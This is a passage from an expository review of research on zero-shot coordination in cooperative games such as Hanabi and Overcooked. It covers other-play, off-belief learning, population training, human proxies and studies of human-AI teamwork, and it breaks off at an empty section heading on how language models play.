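To fix this, researchers aim for zero-shot coordination, which means playing well at the first meeting with a partner trained separately by the same method. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 to achieve this by changing what the program maximises.

It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ relabels the states, actions and observations without changing any probabilities or rewards. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, such as swapping the third and seventh. Swapping the third and tenth is not, because they give different rewards. In Hanabi, the five colours follow identical rules, so all 120 permutations of them are symmetries.

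Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is drawn at random from the symmetries, each with equal probability, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. Suppose both players' policy is "pull the third lever". The relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine equal levers with probability 1/9, so the expected score is 1/9. If the policy is "pull the tenth lever", every relabelling leaves it alone and the score is 0.9. Other-play therefore picks the tenth lever.

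The formula relabels only one player, but it also applies to two strangers who have each made their own arbitrary choices. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, because the game is the same under the new names. Only the difference between their labellings matters, and it is equally random whether one player or both are relabelled at random. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided the game gives them no labels to agree on.

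In every training game, each Hanabi player sees the colours under its own new random relabelling. Ann may point out a card that is red to her and blue to Ben. The hint still tells Ben which of his cards share a colour, but a convention such as "red means discard your first card" no longer works, because Ann's red may be Ben's blue in one game and his green in the next.

Adding other-play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding the card-prediction task as well raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks still developed different strategies.

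Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the game's symmetries, which the programmer has to specify. Ranks aren't interchangeable in Hanabi, since a 1 must be played before a 2 and the deck has more 1s than 5s, so other-play doesn't remove a convention such as "a hint about 1s means play your newest card". It also doesn't remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent in the experiment used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are permuted but confuses a partner who reads colour hints differently.

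Other-play produced a large gain in the original experiment, but it doesn't help in every training set-up. When Yu and colleagues added it to three learning methods, cross-play scores fell each time, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 with SAD.

### Off-belief learning

Arbitrary conventions come from how a player interprets its partner's past actions. Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes that interpretation by separating what an agent assumes about past play from what it assumes about future play. A self-play agent assumes that its partner has followed the current policy so far and will keep following it. An off-belief agent assumes that everyone has followed a fixed base policy π₀ so far and will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

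When it is Ben's turn, the method works like this.

1. Ben lists the hands he could be holding and gives each a probability, as if π₀ had produced every action so far.
2. For each action he could take, he works out the average final score over those hands, assuming that everyone follows π₁ for the rest of the game.
3. He chooses the action with the highest average. That choice is what π₁ prescribes.

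As a formula, the value of Ben's position is

V^(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) · V^π₁(τ).

Here τⁱ is what Ben has observed and done, and τ is a possible complete history of the game, including the cards he cannot see. B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of that history if everyone has followed π₀, and V^π₁(τ) is the expected score from there on if everyone follows π₁.

The simplest base policy picks actions at random. A random player is as likely to point out a red card when it is playable as when it isn't, so its hints convey only their literal content. In the earlier example, where Ann points out Ben's one red card, Ben would still put the chance that he can play it at about three in ten and would not ask why she chose that hint. Hu and colleagues call such a policy grounded. Ann still has a reason to give hints, because she expects Ben to make good use of the facts she reveals. If she wants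 him to play the card, she can also tell him its rank.

A small game from the same paper shows why the two assumptions have to differ. Ann sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Ben has to name it. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Ann can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Ben sees the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Ben can quit and earn 0.5.

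- Self-play agents agree on a code for the light and earn 10. About half of the separate runs choose the opposite code, so a pair of strangers gets either 10 or −10.
- An off-belief Ben learns nothing from the light, because a random Ann would use it in the same way for either animal. He would quit for 0.5. Ann foresees this, compares 0.5 with 1 for quitting and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier, and removes the barrier. Separate runs all do the same.
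- An agent that simply plays its best response to a random partner expects Ben to guess at random even after he has seen the animal. It quits for 1.

Off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given base policy π₀ and a given setting for how strongly players favour the better action. The last player's beliefs depend only on π₀, so the last move is determined. That determines the best move before it, and so on back to the start. In principle, two laboratories that use the same base policy and setting get the same program.

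Players can then repeat the process. The random policy produces level 1, level 1 serves as the base policy for level 2, and so on. A level 2 player assumes that its partner has been acting sensibly and sharing useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looked good, the player infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. Conventions reappear, but each level derives them from the one below, so they don't depend on chance in a particular training run. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) cites a measure of agents' use of conventions, which rose from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

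For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a second network to predict which cards a player holds, given the base policy. At each step, the learning program draws a hand from these predictions, simulates its move and the partner's reply, and learns from the result. The table shows average scores with two players. Rank Bot is one of the other-play agents, which mostly signal through ranks. Color Bot received extra reward early in training for giving colour hints.

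| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 agents show that players can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi with almost no conventions. When these agents played a card, they knew both its colour and its rank more than 60 per cent of the time. By level 4, agents score about three points more by interpreting their partner's choices. When paired with a human proxy, a program trained on human games, the agents also did better than other-play agents.

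Results with bots trained in other ways are mixed. Other-play scores 22.81 with Rank Bot, which is effectively the same kind of agent, but only 4.05 with Color Bot. Off-belief agents did better with Color Bot at every level, but with Rank Bot they got worse after level 2. Adding levels makes the agents agree more closely with one another, but doesn't always bring their play closer to that of a given unfamiliar partner.

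The guarantee of a single solution also holds only when players take turns. Hu and colleagues suggest converting simultaneous choices into turns, with each choice hidden until all are made. This does not help in the lever game. The player who moves second assumes a random partner, so the nine better levers look equally good and the player picks one of them. The player who moves first expects this and also picks one of the nine, so they match one time in nine. Other-play solves this game because it uses the symmetries between the levers, which off-belief learning does not.

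### Keeping choices random during training

The highest cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi now come from a much simpler change, a larger entropy bonus. Many learning methods add a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of a player's choices, so that the program doesn't stop exploring too soon. Forkel and colleagues raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, the agents always take the action they rate most probable, which recovers most of the performance lost to the added randomness.

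This works because, like other-play, it leads the program to respect the game's symmetries, though here nobody has to list them. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy must treat interchangeable options alike. If it favoured the third lever over the seventh, swapping their labels would give a different policy where training could equally well end, which would contradict the proof. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every possible history and makes exact, infinitely small adjustments. Neural networks do neither, so their behaviour has to be tested.

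In two-player Hanabi, the agents averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. The best earlier method, a later version of off-belief learning, averaged 24.30. Cross-play scores rose from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. With five players and a weight of 0.08, they rose from 0.32 to 21.27, and a different network design raised them to 23.59. Much of the drop that earlier papers blamed on ordinary self-play therefore came from one setting that researchers had kept low. Training one two-player agent took more than 40 hours on the researchers' hardware, while six levels of off-belief learning took more than 240.

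A large bonus can also prevent learning. Suppose the penalty for removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game is 8 points instead of 5. Removing it still earns 10 − 8 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for quitting. But the bonus keeps Ben's guesses partly random during training, so he sometimes gets the animal wrong even when he can see it, and Ann learns to quit. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from separate training runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that they could hardly play.

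### Partners trained by other methods

All the best cross-play scores above come from pairing agents trained by the same method. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) also paired each agent with 40 unfamiliar partners, which they had trained by four ordinary self-play methods. Off-belief agents averaged 23.80 with one another but 3.80 with the unfamiliar partners, the lowest score with those partners of any method compared, including plain self-play.

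The result fits how off-belief agents interpret hints. They assume that a partner has been sharing useful facts, as other off-belief agents do. But a self-play partner may have learned that a colour hint means "discard your first card", and an off-belief agent that reads the hint as information about the coloured cards can misplay as a result. Agents with a fixed way of reading hints can therefore understand each other perfectly but misread partners that use hints differently.

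Yu and colleagues measured how much an agent's score with a new partner depends on that partner's resemblance to the one it trained with. They trained 30 agents with three self-play methods, paired them in all 900 combinations, and ran 10,000 games for each pairing. For every pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would choose the same action as the training partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this agreement, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for the three methods. Designers can't make an unknown partner more familiar, but they can train an agent with more kinds of partner.

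### Training with varied partners

Yu and colleagues tried a simple way to add variety. In the last fifth of training, they replaced the partner's chosen action with a random one 20 per cent of the time. For one of the three methods, this raised the average score from 7.70 to 11.38 with partners of the same kind and from 9.97 to 12.14 with others. Both averages also rose for the other two methods.

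A more thorough approach builds a population of partners and trains one main agent to play well with all of them. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called one such method fictitious co-play. It trains several self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at different points in training. The separate runs produce players with different conventions, and the saved copies differ in skill because the early ones haven't learned much yet. When paired with unfamiliar programs in a two-player cooking game, the main agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, by play within a population, or with a model of human players. People also did better with it and preferred it as a partner.

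Independent runs may still produce similar partners, so adversarial diversity methods make partners different on purpose. As Hui and colleagues describe the idea, training lowers the scores that members of the population get with one another, while each member still has to play well with its own copy. If one partner reads red as "play", training pushes the next one to learn something else. But an agent can also meet this goal by detecting a stranger and deliberately playing badly, and a main agent learns nothing useful from such a partner.

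Training a population of partners takes a lot of computing resources, because each partner normally needs its own network and its own store of past games. Scalable population training, a method Hui and colleagues published in November 2025, reduces these demands by having all partners share one large network. Each partner has only a small network of its own on top to choose its actions. A penalty in training discourages the partners from rating the same action highly in the same situation. Without the penalty, the partners soon made the same choice almost every time, and the main agent did worse with new partners.

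The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi with populations of five partners. Trajectory diversity favours partners that produce different sequences of play, and maximum-entropy population training favours partners whose combined actions are varied. Hui and colleagues ran both methods inside their own shared network.

| Method | With its own kind | With 40 self-play strangers |
|---|---|---|
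| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Trajectory diversity | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| Scalable population training | 20.77 | 15.95 |

All three population methods score over ten points higher than off-belief learning with the unfamiliar partners, but lower than it when agents trained by the same method play together. The differences among the three are less certain, because the new method leads the maximum-entropy population by 0.31 points, much less than the error of about 3 points that Hui and colleagues report for each.

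The main advantage of scalable population training is that the population can grow. With five players and a fixed memory limit, the older designs had room for only one partner, and the better of them averaged 6.69 with strangers. Scalable population training had room for eight and averaged 11.39. The score rose from 6.18 with two partners to 11.35 with five, but stayed level at eight and fell to 9.10 with fifteen. The strangers all came from related self-play methods, so doing well with them does not show that a main agent can play with hand-written programs or people.

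### Adapting after the first game

If no fixed policy suits every partner, a program could learn about a partner while playing. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, tested how quickly trained Hanabi agents do this. They measured adaptation regret, the total number of points an agent falls short of a target C* over T games with a new partner:

R_T = T · C* − E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T],

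where C_t is the score in game t and C* is 25. An agent that averages 5 points over the first 1,000 games and 20 over the next 1,000 has a regret of 20,000 + 5,000 = 25,000. A low regret requires a good start, fast improvement or both.

The learners were trained with two ordinary self-play methods, versions of these with other-play, and off-belief learning. Each learner then continued training with each of five partners whose policies stayed fixed. Learners trained with zero-shot methods started poorly with partners trained by other methods, and every learner needed millions of games to adapt well. For comparison, Bard and colleagues had proposed letting an agent watch ten games.

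Programs that play well with others trained by the same method also did not reliably adapt faster to new partners. With the most varied set of partners, an off-belief agent and a simple self-play agent started at about the same score. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after 200,000. Off-belief learning reached the highest final score, though one of the five partners was also an off-belief agent. Both self-play methods did better without other-play.

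Such slow adaptation is unsurprising. The agents adjust the weights of a network a little after each batch of games, as in their original training, which never rewarded them for working out a partner's conventions quickly. Changing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of games played in parallel helped considerably, but no agent adapted well to a group of partners without playing thousands of games. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a single game. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues still described play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as unsolved.

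### When players do not share exact knowledge of the game

Other-play and off-belief learning both assume that the game is common knowledge, because separate designers can only reach the same policy if they start from the same rules and payoffs. This assumption holds in Hanabi, but Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that it is unrealistic elsewhere, for example when robots from different manufacturers have to work together after an earthquake and each has its own imperfect model of the site.

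Another lever game tests this problem. Three levers have random payoffs of around 5 points, and each player sees a separate, slightly wrong copy of them. The players lose 2 points if they choose different levers. Suppose Ann sees payoffs of 6, 5 and 3 while Ben sees 5, 7 and 3. If each pulls the lever that looks best, Ann pulls the first and Ben the second, although both have reasoned correctly from what they see.

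Anwar and colleagues solve this by describing a larger game in which the true payoffs are part of the hidden state and each player's inaccurate copy of them is a private observation. All players know the rules of this larger game, including how payoffs vary and how inaccurate the copies tend to be, so methods such as other-play apply to it unchanged.

Agents trained this way coordinated well with partners whose information was as accurate as their own. When one player had better information, the pair did only as well as two players with the worse information. Training with many levels of accuracy removed this weakness in a 16-round version of the lever game that shows each player the partner's previous choice. A player with exact payoffs and one with very inaccurate payoffs then did about as well as two players with exact payoffs, because the better-informed player could lead. This training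 made little difference in the one-round version because the players cannot learn from each other.

Both players need the broader training, since it gave little or no improvement when only one of them had it. The approach also still relies on common knowledge, because players must agree on the range of possible games and errors. In the 16-round game, agents coped well when their estimates of a partner's accuracy were somewhat wrong. The experiments used small artificial games, and results in the lever game got worse as the number of players rose to five.

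### Choosing together during the game

Removing arbitrary conventions can leave players with nothing to coordinate on. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, players trained with other-play would have no odd lever to choose, and strangers would pick the same one one time in ten. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a card alignment game built around this problem. Two players see five cards and have seven steps to deliberate before each privately picks one. They earn 1 point if they pick the same card. During training, each player sees the colours and positions in its own random order, so "always pick green" and "always pick the leftmost" can't become conventions.

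The method, MATE, is inspired by how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much the agent attends to each part of the picture. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map, rearranged to match its own ordering of the cards. An extra training objective rewards the agent for attending to the cards, and in particular to the card its partner will attend to next. Over the seven steps, the two maps converge on one card, and both players pick it.

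MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time in self-play and 82 per cent with partners from separate runs. Ordinary agents always matched in self-play, but with partners from separate runs they matched only one time in five, which is the level of chance. Other-play agents stayed at chance in both cases, and a large entropy bonus did not raise matching between separate runs above chance either.

The comparison with other-play is uneven, since MATE gives players a channel that the other-play agents lacked. Benintendi and colleagues got more telling results by removing parts of the method. Agents that received the partner's map without the goal of attending to the cards stayed at chance. Separately trained agents that had both the map and the goal but no random reordering also stayed at chance, because they went back to arbitrary conventions. The channel helps new partners only if its signals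 refer to something both players can see.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in two other games. In one, where two players must collect apples together within a time limit, it averaged 0.446 in cross-play, against 0.229 for ordinary training. In the other, a cooking game where only one player knows the recipe, it averaged 132.2, against 125.3 for the best version with a large entropy bonus, a difference well within the margin of error. The players' fields of view in the cooking game overlapped only about two-thirds of the time, and when they did, they shared only about a fifth of what each player could see. This limited how much shared attention could help.

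MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and both partners must be able to send and read attention maps. In Hanabi, showing a partner which card you are thinking about would break the rules on communication. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with partners trained by the same method, so their results don't show whether a person and an agent could follow each other's attention.

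## How well do trained programs play with people?

People score fairly well with some trained programs, but usually lower than those programs score with others of the same kind. They may also dislike a partner they score well with. In a 2021 experiment, people did about as well in Hanabi with a learned partner as with a hand-written one, but strongly preferred the hand-written one. Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers often test with human proxies, which are programs trained on human games. A public challenge launched in 2025 provides such proxies, and the best two-player score with them is 21.04 points out of 25, achieved by an off-belief agent trained without any human games.

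### One learned partner and one hand-written partner

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with people when they introduced it in 2020. People averaged 15.8 points with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a similar agent trained by ordinary self-play. However, each person played only one game with each agent, and the games used only two deck orders.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. After a practice game, 29 adults each played three two-player games with an other-play agent and three with the hand-written program SmartBot. They weren't told which program they were playing with, and not all of them started with the same one. After each game they rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end they compared the two partners directly on eight questions.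 Siu and colleagues expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

Neither expectation held. Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.71). Practice mattered more, since participants scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first.

In the direct comparison, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. They were divided only on which partner took more mental effort. Comments suggest that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

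The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave the other-play agent much lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten did. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally.

### Why the scores and the ratings differed

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Over three games with each partner, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, so their dislike of the other-play agent can't have come from poor results.

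Most of the questions were about whether the partner's moves made sense, which a player can judge long before the final score is known. If Ann points out a playable card and her partner discards it, she has wasted a token and no longer knows what her hints mean to the partner. The team may still recover and finish with a good score. In the experiment, ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and ratings of the partner's play were not significantly related to it.

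Siu and colleagues trace the confusion to other-play's assumption that the partner has used the same method to prepare for play with strangers. Human players instead tend to agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards. Other-play can also leave some arbitrary conventions in place, and a person is unlikely to work them out in three games. Experts may suffer most because they usually act by recognising familiar types of situation, and much of that experience is useless with a partner whose moves fit no pattern they know.

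The equal scores are weaker evidence than the ratings. With 29 people, three games per partner and no control over the decks, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also compared only one program of each type, so the result may not hold for learned and hand-written partners in general.

A later study found a similar order of preference with other programs. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games with another person, two with the hand-written agent Piers and two with a version of Rainbow, a learning program. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale, and the averages were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow. But this Rainbow had learned by playing only with Piers, a method known to produce agents that do badly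 with anyone else. The students also found out whether their partner was a person or a program before rating it, which may have influenced the ratings.

### How a partner's hints affect human play

A program can also make people play worse by choosing unhelpful hints. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 2,040 two-player games from a 2017 experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, in which 228 people played with three hand-written programs. The software picked the partner at random for each game. One program, Outer, gives informative hints without considering what the person will do next. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

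For every card a person played, Fukushima and colleagues calculated how likely it was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The average was between 38 and 41 per cent with all three partners. The actual failure rates were 14.4 per cent with Full, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 34.4 per cent with Outer. People could therefore infer far more from the hints of Full and Intentional, which reason about intended actions, than from those of Outer.

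Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards across the whole hand than the other two programs' hints, but fewer for the cards they pointed out. They also pointed out playable cards less often. When people played a card right after one of Outer's hints, the play failed 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for the other two programs. People seem to have read hints as advice about what to play, even though Outer did not choose its hints for that purpose.

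The scores were low overall. If a lost game counts as zero, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. Pairs of people in a separate sample from an online Hanabi site averaged 18.5, but players on that site are more practised, so the gap isn't due to the programs alone. Two participants accounted for more than half of the human plays in the 2017 experiment, but the difference between Outer and the other two programs remained when every participant counted equally and when the same people's games with different partners were compared.

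### Building human proxies

Experiments like these are hard to repeat for every new program. In June 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) as a cheaper, standardized test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, the same online site. Its players follow a published set of conventions, which they combine in different ways depending on their skill. The researchers used these games to train four programs as human proxies, two for each team size.

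The first step is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did next. The network receives everything one player had seen and done up to that point and gives a probability for each possible action. Training raises the probability of the action the person took. The network has a memory of earlier turns, and the colours are shuffled during training so that it does not treat red differently from blue.

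A clone copies good play as long as the game resembles those it learned from. An unusual move can lead to a position that few people have faced, where the clone may choose badly and reach an even less familiar one. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the clones lost all their lives about 71 per cent of the time, even though they had learned from more than 46,000 games.

In the second step, the clone plays with itself and improves through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

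L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP).

Here θ stands for the weights of the proxy's network, π_BC is the clone's policy and π_HP is the proxy's. L_IPPO is the usual loss of independent PPO and falls as the proxy learns to score more points. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between scoring and imitation. The last term measures how far the two policies differ after a given history τⁱ:

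D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP) = Σ_a π_BC(a | τⁱ) · ln [π_BC(a | τⁱ) / π_HP(a | τⁱ)].

Suppose the clone would give a hint with probability 0.8 and discard with probability 0.2. If the proxy has the same probabilities, the penalty is 0. If the proxy instead hints with probability 0.1 and discards with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.8 · ln 8 + 0.2 · ln (0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. That change is worthwhile only if it improves the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

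The two-player proxies used λ = 0.2 and 0.3, and the three-player proxies used 0.1 and 0.15. The extra training raised average self-play scores by three to four points with two players and by about 14 to 16 points with three. The three-player proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4 per cent of games.

### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues first tested how well the proxies predicted moves in human games kept out of training. The two-player proxies' top-ranked action matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the clones'. Hanabi often allows more than one sensible move, and the person's choice was among the proxy's top four of 20 actions in 95 per cent of cases. With three players, the top-ranked action matched 43 to 44 per cent of the time.

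They also paired the proxies with the original clones, which stay closer to human conventions but play less reliably. In three-player games, a clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies must have kept enough of the clone's conventions to play well with it. Proxies and people were almost identical on two simple measures of style, how often players give hints and how much they know about the cards they play.

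The clearest evidence that the penalty matters comes from several versions of a two-player agent, all trained from the same clone but with different values of λ. With λ = 0, the agent improved its self-play score but cooperated badly with the clone. It predicted human moves correctly only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the clone, so starting from human play does not keep an agent's play close to that of humans. With λ = 0.08, accuracy rose to 57 per cent. Very high values brought accuracy close to the clone's, but the agent again lost some games, as the clone had.

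Finally, the researchers reviewed one game move by move and judged that 88 per cent of the proxies' moves followed the site's conventions. Many of the errors looked like ones a person would make, such as applying the wrong convention. All these checks use games or conventions from the same community, so they show that the proxies resemble its members, but not that they resemble people in general.

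### The first leaderboard

To enter the challenge, researchers register an agent and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games per team size. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train against them. Each agent sees only what a player in its seat would see. Entrants may use 3,079 published human games, of which 1,000 for each team size are meant for training and the rest for checking progress.

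Dizdarević and colleagues entered the first agents themselves. The best response to a clone is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a clone as its fixed partner. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, played from written descriptions of the game, without any training on Hanabi. In one version, the description also explained the site's conventions. The agents in the last two rows used the full human dataset and serve as reference points.

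| Method | Human games for training | 2 players, mean | 2 players, median | 3 players, mean | 3 players, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Cloning, then regularised learning | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
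| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | No Hanabi training | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No Hanabi training | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Cloning alone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
| Human proxies together | Full dataset | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Other-play reached at least 19 points in half of its two-player games but averaged only 13.91, because a minority of games ended with very low scores. DeepSeek-R1's two-player median was 0, so it lost all its lives in at least half of those games, even when it was given the conventions.

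With three players, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest average of the ordinary entries, 0.59 points above cloning with regularised learning. It played only 100 games because of the cost, too few to distinguish such a small lead from luck. Off-belief learning, the two-player leader, is missing from the three-player results because the researchers had no trained three-player version.

AH2AC2's blog post lists the same initial entries. None of them uses a language model released in 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well current models would play with the proxies.

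### Why 1,000 human games helped less than none

The agent with the best two-player score had no human games to learn from, and the agents that had them scored lower. Human games still helped, since ordinary self-play averaged 10.16 points with the proxies, and learning to play with a model trained to imitate people raised this to 19.41. But 1,000 games were too few to train a good imitation.

The small two-player clone predicted 46 per cent of human moves in unseen games, against 67 per cent for clones trained on the full dataset. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns and three misplays lose all the points, so a player that often goes wrong in unfamiliar positions rarely finishes. An agent that trains with this clone also learns to deal with mistakes that the proxies don't make. With the full dataset, which is about a hundred times as large, the same best-response method averaged 22.59,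 almost as much as the proxies score together.

Off-belief learning avoids this problem because it can play as many simulated games as it needs. Its levels build up from the literal content of hints and seem to produce habits close enough to human ones. Off-belief agents did badly with unfamiliar self-play programs in the experiments by Hui and colleagues, so a general ability to play with anyone can't explain their success with the proxies. A plausible explanation is that people, too, mostly use hints to share useful facts about cards worth playing or keeping, while self-play programs may use them as an arbitrary code. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

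The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the best-response agents used a simple network without memory. Still, it shows that researchers lack a good way to use a small sample of human games to improve an agent that already plays sensibly with strangers.

An optional part of the challenge asks agents to predict people's moves, and it ranks them very differently from actual play. The small two-player clone had the lowest prediction error of the ordinary entries, at 0.86, but the worst score in actual play. Off-belief learning had an error of 1.33. The best response to a clone came second in actual play but had an error of 10.82, meaning it often assigned almost no probability to the move the person made. It had learned which moves work well with a human-like partner, and these need not be the moves a person would make in its position.

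### What proxies leave out

A program's score with the proxies is used to predict how well it would play with people, but the challenge team has not yet checked that prediction. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies and compare those games with games between people.

The proxies also represent an unusual group, whose members practise a shared set of conventions and average 23.09 points in the dataset's two-player games. The dataset appears to leave out games in which the team lost all its lives, since those count as 0 and the lowest two-player score is 1. The published games are even more selective, with no two-player score below 13. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* uses a separate sample from the same site that includes weaker games and averages 18.52. An agent that does well with the proxies has therefore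 shown that it can play with something like a skilled regular, but a beginner would give different hints and make different mistakes.

A proxy also cannot change how it plays from one game to the next. Its network stores information about the moves of the current game and can respond to a partner who plays oddly, but its weights stay fixed, so the next partner faces the same policy. Participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues improved between their first and second sets of games. They also lost trust in a partner and sometimes stopped trying, which a proxy never does. The challenge might therefore underrate an agent that people could learn to understand, or overrate one they would soon refuse to play with.

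*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested a new training method with both proxies and people in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs, which the paper attributes to differences in how well participants knew the game.

### The same program at machine speed and human speed

Overcooked shows that playing with people can be difficult even without hidden information. Both players see the whole kitchen, but they can't talk and they act at the same time, so each has to anticipate where the other will go and which job they will do. Timing matters in a way that it doesn't in Hanabi, where players take turns.

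In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) trained one policy through self-play and varied only its speed to test the effect on play with people. In the first study, the policy acted at its natural speed of one decision per frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals taken from the recorded play of human pairs. The analysis included 91 people who played with the fast version, 85 who played with the slow version and 62 pairs of people. Each person played all 20 rounds with the same partner.

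The researchers took the average number of soups delivered by mixed teams of a person and a program, and divided it by the average for human pairs or program pairs, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixed teams did better than both other types. The ratio was 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed.

This does not mean that slowing the program made mixed teams almost six times as productive. Pairs of programs also slowed down and lost their large lead over human pairs, so the mixed teams had a much lower standard to meet. Roessling and colleagues state that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance. At both speeds, mixed teams delivered less than either human pairs or pairs of programs.

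The partners divided the work differently depending on the program's speed. People did more than the fast program at every stage of the job. The slow program put more of the onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

The program had trained only with copies that acted as fast as it did, never with a partner who took many frames to make each move, as a person did. Slowing the program down brought the person's relative pace closer to that of its training partners, but it still had no training with human habits. Roessling and colleagues suggest training future agents with partners that act at many different speeds.

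## How well do language models play Hanabi?

In the largest published test, the best language models average about 15 to 18 points out of 25 when copies of one model fill every seat. The best trained programs score much higher in self-play, but they need millions of practice games, and the language models had no special training for Hanabi. The models in that test all date from 2025 or earlier, and no published study appears to give scores under the standard rules for a model released in 2026.

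### How a language model takes a turn

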